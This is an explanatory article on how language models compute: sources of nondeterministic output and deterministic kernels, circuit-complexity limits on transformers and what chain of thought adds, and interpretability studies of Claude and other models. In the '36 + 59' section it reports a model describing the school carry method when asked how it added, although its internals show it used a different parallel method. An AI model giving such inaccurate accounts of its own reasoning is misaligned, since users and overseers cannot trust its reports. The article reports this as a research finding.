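A much larger model shows the same pattern. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the likeliest token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

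But the path matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a single run. A researcher who reports that a new method solves two more AIME problems may have measured only the effect of a different batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many runs with random sampling, or using FP32 for a single run that always picks the most likely token. Gond and colleagues mention that safety audits also need exact repetition, since an auditor who finds a harmful answer will want to reproduce it.

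### Making outputs repeatable

Researchers disagree about where the different groupings come from. Yuan and colleagues point to the timing of threads on the GPU, where a sum may depend on which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this can happen but denies that it explains the behaviour of language models. Its engineers multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. They argue that the kernels in a normal forward pass don't add numbers in order of arrival.

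On their account, the cause is batch size. A kernel may split a long sum among several multiprocessors when the batch is small, and keep it on one when the batch is large. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their requests can change how the chip groups the additions for a user's answer, though they pass no information into it. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, since their set-ups differed in batch size as well as in GPU type and number.

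Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that always group a sum in the same way. When attention covers 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 because keeping the chip busy takes four pieces. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, which here leaves a last piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower in a separate test with Qwen3-8B, taking 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary kernels.

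Other teams have reduced the slowdown or tried to avoid it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its deterministic version of SGLang, a program that many companies use to serve models. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the fixed-grouping versions of three common operations took 2.12 to 5.61 times as long as the standard ones. Its method keeps most standard kernels and fills each batch to a constant size during generation, so that the kernels' grouping stays the same.

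Gond and colleagues object that fixed kernels slow down everybody in a batch even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In their test with eleven requests, one such user reduced SGLang's output from 931 to 415 tokens a second. They borrow the idea of speculative decoding instead:

1. The model generates a run of tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch happens to be available.
2. The same model processes these tokens again in a single pass of a fixed size, so the kernels group their sums in the same way every time.
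3. The software keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second pass and discards the rest.
4. It also replaces the stored activations with those from the second pass. Otherwise, small differences in the key-value cache could affect later tokens.

With this method, the system generated 911 tokens a second for the eleven requests combined. Disagreements were uncommon, and even when every request had to be repeatable, the system had to recompute at most 11% of tokens in any workload tested.

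Controlling the kernels alone does not guarantee the same result. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the surrounding software also controls how a prompt is divided and which parts of the cache are reused. If it passes different data to a kernel, the result can change even though the kernel groups its sums consistently. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) documents a similar dependence on the batch and identifies no tested equivalent remedy.

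Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training adjusts its weights according to how those answers score. One program often generates the answers while another calculates the adjustments, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, training without any correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly either when the two programs agreed bit for bit or with a standard statistical correction.

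Fixed kernels make results repeatable on one kind of machine, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or software version may still give a different result. Identical FP32 scores on L40S and A100 GPUs suggest that higher precision helps, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers on their set of 500 maths problems diverged between set-ups.

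## Which problems can be solved in parallel, and which need steps in order?

In the shell game, an operator hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups two at a time, and a player has to say where the ball ends up. Most players follow the ball, so 1,024 swaps take them 1,024 steps. A group of people working together could find the answer in ten rounds, even though where each swap sends the ball depends on where the ball was. For some other problems that look no harder, nobody knows a similarly fast method. The difference affects what a language model can work out before it writes anything.

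### Five cups

Put five cups in a row with the ball under the first, and make four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 5. The ball moves to 2, then 3, then 5, then 4. The other method ignores the ball at first. For each pair of swaps, someone works out where a ball would end up from each of the five positions:

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
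| After the first two swaps | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| After the last two swaps alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| After all four | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Two people can fill in the first two rows at the same time, because neither needs to know where the ball is. The bottom row comes from looking up each entry of the first row in the second. In the first row, a ball at 1 goes to 3, and in the second, a ball at 3 goes to 4, so a ball that starts at 1 ends at 4.

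With 1,024 swaps, the first round produces 512 such rows, the second 256 and the tenth just one, the same pattern as adding numbers in pairs. This method takes about 5,100 lookups, compared with 1,024 for following the ball, but its longest chain is ten combinations. It works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order, and because the row for 512 swaps has five entries, just like the row for two.

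### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, repeatedly, according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell at 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, as *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) puts it, and a cell at 1 stays at 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. A row that starts as 00001, with zeros on either side, becomes 00011, then 00111, 01101 and 11111.

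Steps of Rule 110 can also be combined, but as far as anyone knows, the result doesn't stay small as it does with the swaps. Two steps make a new rule, which gives a cell's later value from the five cells centered on it. The table for this rule has 32 entries, compared with eight for the original. For four steps the table has 512 entries, and for ten it has about two million. A table that gives a cell's value after 1,024 steps would need so many entries that the number has 617 digits.

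Tables still help a little. A computer with the two-million-entry table could advance ten steps at a time, which cuts 1,024 rounds to 103, but that's far more than ten.

There might be a cleverer description than a table. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can run any computer program, given a suitable starting row, which is one reason to doubt this. Liu and colleagues argue from his result that one has to simulate every step in sequence. But *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can also run any program, though only very inefficiently, so this ability alone doesn't rule out a shortcut for predicting them.

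Neary and Woods proved a stronger result, that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, according to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009). P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that if one P-complete problem had a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one. "Fast" here means that the longest chain of steps grows only like a power of log n, with a reasonable number of processors. The class of problems with such methods is called NC. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

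### Problems that need only a fixed depth

Theorists use circuits to compare problems more finely. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a 0 or a 1 from their inputs. The number of gates corresponds to work, and the length of the longest path from an input to the output, called the circuit's depth, corresponds to serial depth. Each input length has its own circuit, and theorists examine how these circuits grow as the inputs get longer.

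TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1.

Fixed depth is enough for some problems that look sequential. With only two cups, the ball ends where it started if the number of swaps is even. Suppose the operator has four turns and on each one either swaps the cups or leaves them alone. A circuit can find the answer in three layers:

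1. Four threshold gates check whether there were at least one, two, three and four swaps.
2. Two more gates reverse the answers for "at least two" and "at least four".
3. A last threshold gate checks whether at least three of the resulting four values are 1. If so, the number of swaps is odd.

After three swaps, the values are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the gate indicates an odd number of swaps. After two swaps, they are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so it doesn't. The circuit needs many more gates for 1,024 turns, but still only three layers.

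Games with three or four cups also need only a fixed depth, but a fixed depth seems not to be enough for five. (The same property of rearrangements of five objects rules out a general formula for equations of the fifth degree.) David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is also believed but not proved, no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

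| Problem with n swaps or steps | Longest chain, by the best method known | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Two cups | fixed | TC⁰ |
| Five cups | grows like log n | NC¹, probably outside TC⁰ |
| One cell of Rule 110 | almost proportional to n | P-complete, probably outside NC |

### Why one forward pass stays within TC⁰

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers after a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The operations in a layer are mostly multiplications, long sums and divisions, and threshold circuits can do all of these in a fixed depth if the numbers are short enough. The proof lets the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to identify any position in the text. Each layer then corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, and stacking 32 layers gives a deeper circuit, still of fixed depth.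 A longer text makes the circuit wider, because there are more positions, but not deeper.

The formula for the largest Gemma 3 model, 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, grows slightly with the length of the text, T, because it counts additions of two numbers at a time, as an actual chip might perform them. Threshold gates accept any number of inputs, so with them the growing term disappears. Even in the real model, the extra depth goes into adding up attention's longer sums, so it doesn't add layers for following more swaps.

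If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer of this kind can follow five cups, solve systems of linear equations or decide whether two points in a network are connected, for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at a huge scale, and that any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. (They also mention that the limits might help training by leaving fewer possibilities to search through, but say they have no evidence for this.)

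According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. They can do even less under the stricter assumption that they use a fixed number of digits and round after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places such transformers within AC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates. For long enough inputs, they can't tell whether the number of swaps is odd.

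### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. A model tracking a ball under five cups can write the ball's position after every swap, so each forward pass only has to read the last position and apply one more swap. Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero, because the next pass takes that result as input.

"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. Suppose a circuit has two gates, where the first flips the bit x₁ and the second checks whether that result and x₂ are both 1. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate and then 1 for the second.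 At each step, information stored for that position identifies the next gate and its inputs, attention fetches the input values, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's value. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for each input length, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

How much this helps depends on the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, distinguished three cases for an input of length n:

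- If the number of tokens grows like log n, the model gains little or nothing. For an input of 1,024 symbols, ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 different chains. A parallel circuit could try them all at once and keep the one that the model would actually have written.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can recognise every regular language. These are the sets of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Following five cups is such a task, with one state for each arrangement of the cups.
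- If it can grow like any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, including the prediction of Rule 110.

The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the third case would probably be impractical for a large model because it requires so many passes.

The tokens have to carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment in which a model wrote only dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly.

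They also tested the theory by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing among five positions. With a chain of thought, even shallow models could learn the task. A chain of thought also gives a model more information during training, so as a control, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without letting them read those results back as input. These models failed too, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra serial steps.

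Finding the remainder when a sum is divided by seven is a problem in TC⁰. Shallow models in the control group did this well on inputs of moderate length, but a chain of thought still helped on longer ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that writing out steps helped language models on P-complete tasks but not on tasks in TC⁰. The results on sums suggest that this split is less sharp in practice, since a network can fail to learn a parallel method even when it has enough depth to carry it out.

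### Adding layers

A network with enough layers could also combine the swaps in pairs, as the group of people did. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language in texts of up to n tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,024 swaps, that is 45 layers. A looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, can do it in 89 layers, and the same weights work for every length.

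By this formula, a network with 32 layers can handle 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding up.) A 45-layer network could follow the cups in one pass, while a chain of thought of the kind described above takes 1,024.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. With n points in the network, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. The method repeatedly doubles the length of the paths it covers. For example, if one path of at most four links runs from A to B and another from B to C, then a path of at most eight links runs from A to C. Ten doublings cover any path among 1,024 points.

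They point out that 80 layers would therefore be enough for 2.1 billion points. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points. That means about two million tokens for 128 points, the most that 32 layers can handle. For 2.1 billion points it means roughly 10²⁸ tokens, which is too much computation to be practical even though 80 layers is a feasible depth.

Making a network wider helps far less than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows like any fixed power of the input length. They then trained networks of different shapes on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each was at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers doubled that length, close to the four that the theory allows. Doubling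 the width of a six-layer network added only about seven tokens. According to lines fitted to these results, a 24-layer network can handle about 300 tokens, while a six-layer network would need a width of about 200 trillion to do the same. That width is an extrapolation far beyond the four widths tested, which went up to 1,024, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, explain more generally what a layer contributes by comparing a transformer to a large group of machines, each with little memory. In every round, each machine calculates on its own and then exchanges messages with the others. Attention in the transformer corresponds to these messages. Any method that takes R rounds on such machines can run on a transformer with R + 1 layers, and the machines can run a transformer with L layers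 in a number of rounds proportional to L.

This correspondence lets theorists transfer results in both directions. For example, many believe that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. If that's right, transformers of moderate width need about as many layers, so the methods for finding paths are close to the best possible.

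Sanford and colleagues also found a task that looks sequential but suits a parallel design better. The network has to find an earlier occurrence of a token, take the token that followed it, find an earlier occurrence of that one, and so on for k jumps. Jumps combine much as swaps do, so a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and transformers trained on the task needed about that many. Recurrent networks can't do the task efficiently, and neither can shallow transformers with a chain of thought.

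### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They count a problem as inherently serial only if it lies outside NC altogether. By that standard Rule 110 probably qualifies and the five cups don't, although Li and colleagues call both kinds of problem inherently serial.

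Their Sudoku example doesn't properly fit the hypothesis. An ordinary Sudoku has 81 squares, but the theory concerns problems that can grow without limit. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is probably not in P. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the main obstacle in such problems is the amount of work rather than its order.

The problems they do put forward are cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequences of decisions and mathematical questions. The argument for interacting bodies is similar to the one for Rule 110. Idealised billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls can be arranged to form a computer, so predicting their motion in general means running that computer.

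The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues compare a school maths problem to a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating such circuits may be inherently serial when they can be arbitrarily deep, but a typical school problem has only a handful of operations. In a 2021 experiment cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a model with six billion weights solved 20.6% of school maths problems with written steps and 5.2% without. A few dozen layers should be deep enough for a handful of operations, so the lower score without steps probably has more to do with what the model had learned to do within its layers than with how many layers it had.

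Liu and colleagues also collect experimental results. On four sets of maths problems, longer chains of thought did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated task with a humanoid robot, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the problems are inherently serial. A long chain also lets a model correct its earlier mistakes, which can help even on a problem that has a short parallel solution.

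### How far the limits reach

Most of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. Nobody has proved that even one problem in P lies outside TC⁰. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that applying many functions in a row needs a depth proportional to their number either, although this seems natural. The AC⁰ limit is an exception. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of 1s, so that limit holds for any transformer that meets the assumptions about rounding.

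The limits also apply only to inputs that can grow, and they don't specify the length at which a particular network will fail. With five cups, the operator can choose from ten swaps, so there are 10,000 sequences of four swaps, and a network could memorise the answers. For 1,024 swaps there are 10¹⁰²⁴ sequences, which is too many to memorise, but a network with 45 layers could combine the swaps in pairs. Any real model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, and for every problem discussed here, a deep enough network exists to solve it up to that length.

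The limits also apply only when a model must give exact answers on even the hardest inputs, and ordinary inputs are often easier. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can often avoid following a situation step by step because they can look back at the whole text. If the operator lifts a cup to show the ball after 1,000 swaps, a model needs to follow only the remaining 24.

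*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels, with examples from computer programs:

| What the program does | What one needs to find the value of x |
|---|---|
| Sets x to 4 once and never changes it | the line that sets it |
| Sets x to 4 and later to 2 | the most recent such line |
| Adds 5 to x repeatedly | a count of the additions (for remainders, still in TC⁰) |
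| Swaps x with other variables | the whole history, as with the cups |

Only the fourth level includes problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) suggests that such problems could come up in ordinary text, for example in following a program or a chess game written in certain notations.

Models can also fail on problems inside TC⁰. On the same benchmark, a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models tracked sequences of changes well at the first two levels, but got worse at the third and fourth as the sequences grew, and scored nearly zero on the hardest problems. Since the third level lies inside TC⁰, the theoretical limit can't explain the failures there. Transformers trained directly on these tasks failed to generalize to longer sequences even at the first level. The theory describes the best that any choice of weights could achieve, and trained models often do worse.

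### Faster chips and longer chains

All these limits depend on the network's serial depth, not on the chip. Suppose a 32-layer network has learned to combine swaps in pairs and can follow at most 64 of them in one pass. A chip a thousand times as fast would run the 32 layers sooner, but the network would still fail at 1,024 swaps.

How people run the network matters more. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. If the whole text is available in advance, as in training, the network processes it in 96 steps, one per layer. If it has to generate the text token by token, it needs 3,145,728 steps. The weights are the same in both cases, but during generation each pass can build on the tokens that earlier passes produced.

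A network that has learned to write down the ball's position after each swap could therefore track the ball through 1,024 swaps even on a very slow machine. Writing the positions would take about six seconds at six milliseconds per token, as in the H100 example. It would take about 30 hours on EXO Labs' Windows 98 PC, at the speed EXO Labs estimated for a model with a billion weights.

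## What do the insides of trained models show about how they reason?

Circuit theory can establish limits on what a forward pass can compute, but not how a trained model reaches a particular answer. Training doesn't prescribe a method, so a model could work through a chain of dependent steps from layer to layer or combine many short calculations made side by side. Researchers have traced some answers through the activations of trained models and found that several involve both methods.

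### Changing a value inside the network

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. They might find activations that rise and fall with the sum of the first two numbers. This is weak evidence, because a network can carry information that it never uses. A better test is to change those activations and see whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. If the algorithm passes such tests in general, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the network. One test could go like this:

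1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 8 and record the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers, which is 9.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Read the output. If the claim is right, it should be 9 + 3 = 12.

The output would be different under rival claims. If those activations held the total of all three numbers, the output would be 17. If they held the sum of the second and third, it would be 1 + 13 = 14. If the network did not use them, it would still be 6.

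The harder part is knowing which activations to change, because a single unit rarely stands for a single concept. Here is a small example with three concepts and only two activations, which can be negative between layers:

| Active concept | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| spider | 1 | 0 |
| ant | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| bee | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer can multiply each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and add the products. If only "spider" is active, the check gives 1 for "spider" and −0.5 for the other two, and a unit that turns negative totals into zero leaves just "spider". If "spider" and "ant" are both active, their rows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for both concepts give about 0.5. If all three concepts are active, their rows add up to zero, so the later layer detects none of them.

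In this distributed representation, each concept is a direction, meaning a pattern of fixed proportions across several activations, and each activation contributes to several concepts. The representation can hold more concepts than there are activations, provided that few concepts are active at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a likely reason why most units in a language model seem to have several unrelated functions.

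To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the algorithm's variables to patterns of activations, and the choice of map can decide the result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

The three-number example illustrates how this can happen. An unrestricted map could be an enormous table. For the swapped case, where the first two numbers supposedly add up to 9 and the third is 3, the table only has to list some activations that make the network output 12, such as those from 5 + 5 + 2. With such a table, a network that never adds the first two numbers separately could still pass the test.

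Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to directions like those in the small example. But this assumes that models store information as directions, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to limit a map's complexity without an assumption of this kind. All the findings below that come from changing activations depend on this assumption to some extent. Even so, a simple map that predicts the effects of many changes is much better evidence than a table built to fit them.

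### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of it, using 30 million "features" in place of the original units. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how features increased or decreased one another's activity, leading to the answer. They then tested the graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

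The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph of its computation contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Swapping the state gave the clearest evidence for the two steps. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that weren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

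The model also did some of the work on this question in parallel. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on those that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore worked out the state and the kind of answer separately and combined them later.

The same study found a similar division when the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Separate groups of features represented the word, the request for an opposite and the language. They could change one group without changing the others, for example to get a synonym instead of an opposite, still in the right language. But this required activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength, which put the model in a state it would be very unlikely to reach on its own.

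The method has other weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The imitation network leaves out part of what the original does. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model draws on one earlier token and not another. In the opposites example, this hid an important step. Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic, because the procedure fixes certain activations at the values the graph implies. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the one from Austin to Sacramento.

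### 36 + 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The tens have to wait for the carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the same answer, 95, in a single forward pass and by a different method. Lindsey and colleagues found two main pathways:

- One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 fed others for adding about 36 to about 60, and these fed features for a total near 92.
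- The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 fed others for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and these fed features for a total ending in 5.

The model used two pathways to add the numbers. One produced an estimate of about 92, and the other found that the sum ends in 5, using a single-digit addition table that the model had in effect memorised, as people do. Each pathway was a short chain of dependent steps, but neither needed a result from the other until the end, when the model combined them to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

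When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But the graph for the prompt in which it gave the answer had the same features and two pathways as before, so the model had calculated in a different order from the steps it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a different part of training shaped how it adds.

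Some of these features are also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. The features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 were active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

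The model can also use the result of an addition in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answered 27. Two pathways can therefore work on one step in parallel, while the next step depends on the result.

Research on other models supports the picture of parallel arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, identified the individual units that mattered most for simple arithmetic in several language models. Many of these units each followed a rule of thumb, such as raising the scores of answers that fitted when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. No single rule was reliable, but an unordered collection of them, which the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", accounted for most of the models'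 correct answers. The rules combine much like votes, which can be counted in any order.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A model writes a poem one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for the end of a line before it starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

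These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words before the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

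A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), used another method and found the same behaviour in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night", the model originally ended its second line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's activations, the line ended with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so it must have depended on a word that the model hadn't yet written.

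Here the model picks candidates for the last word of a line before it writes the rest, and the earlier words depend on that choice. The transformer architecture allows this because the forward pass at the line break computes the plan and leaves it in the activations, where later passes can use it through attention. But a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, at the same position or earlier ones, so passing on a plan this way doesn't extend the longest possible chain of steps, whereas writing a token does.

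Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the imitation network may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan.

### Rearranging the layers

Changing the order of a trained model's layers often isn't disastrous, which suggests that not every layer carries out the next step of an argument. Each layer adds its results to a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and the next layer reads that total. If a layer doesn't use what the previous few layers added, it can run before or alongside them with the same result.

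In the 2024 paper *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Qi Sun and colleagues took trained models, including Llama 2, and skipped some of the middle layers, shuffled them, or ran them side by side on the same input and averaged the results, without retraining. The models got worse gradually. Changing the order of the layers hurt performance more on mathematics and reasoning than on tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of a text. This suggests that much of what neighbouring middle layers do needs no strict order, and that reasoning depends more on their order.

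The number of layers is thus only an upper limit on how many successive steps a model takes. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that depth models use, comparing models of the same design trained in different ways. In a standard model, the later layers tend to contribute less to the output. The researchers used an extra trained component to read off an answer after each layer, on tasks such as "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?". The standard model's accuracy stopped rising at an earlier layer than the other models' accuracy did.

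One alternative is to start training with a shallow model and repeatedly duplicate layers in the middle until it reaches full depth. The finished model has the same structure and as many separate layers as a standard one, and training takes about 80% of the computation. Another is to use a few layers several times in each forward pass, as a looped transformer does. The table gives percentages of correct answers for models based on a design with 1.7 billion weights:

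| Model | Different layers | Layers run per pass | Copying words and tracking variables | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, shallow | 4 | 4 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Looped | 4 | 24 | 33.8 | 3.4 |
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| Grown from the middle | 24 | 24 | 48.0 | 18.2 |

The two models in the bottom rows have the same theoretical depth, but the grown one did much better on the simple reasoning tasks and relied more on its later layers. The looped model has only four different layers, but by repeating them it ran just as many layers as the standard one and matched it on these tasks. It did far worse on the word problems, and looped models were generally weaker on factual knowledge too, so repeating layers doesn't make up for having fewer weights.

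Kapl and colleagues also swapped layers in these models and found that the fully looped models were more sensitive to layer order than the grown ones. Models that looped only their middle layers, with separate layers before and after the loop, were about as robust as the grown models. Better reasoning scores and heavier use of late layers appear together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, because duplicating layers could help in other ways. Still, it seems clear that two networks of the same depth can use it very differently.

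### A workspace inside the network

Psychologists have long described human thought as a slow, narrow process on top of many fast, parallel ones. In the 1980s, Bernard Baars developed this idea into global workspace theory, which says that specialised parts of the brain handle things like vision and movement in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts breathing, which usually needs no attention, with a plan for where to go shopping, which a person can describe and change.

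The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of global workspace theory based on nerve cells. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the human workspace can attend to only one thing at a time, so attending to one thing can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds. If a language model had a similar workspace, its reasoning might be more serial than the processing in the surrounding network.

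Gurnee and colleagues looked for one by asking which words the activations at each layer make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculated how a tiny change in each activation would change the activations at the last layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a grid of numbers, J. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens then computes

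scores = W J h,

where h is the list of activations at that layer and W is the model's own grid for turning final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations would, on average, lead the model to produce. The researchers call the part of the activations that combines a few of these word directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

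In a test of the lens, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. All three numbers began rising in the lens's ranking about a third of the way through the network. But 21 reached first place roughly 71% of the way through, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed that the model used the intermediate results in this order.

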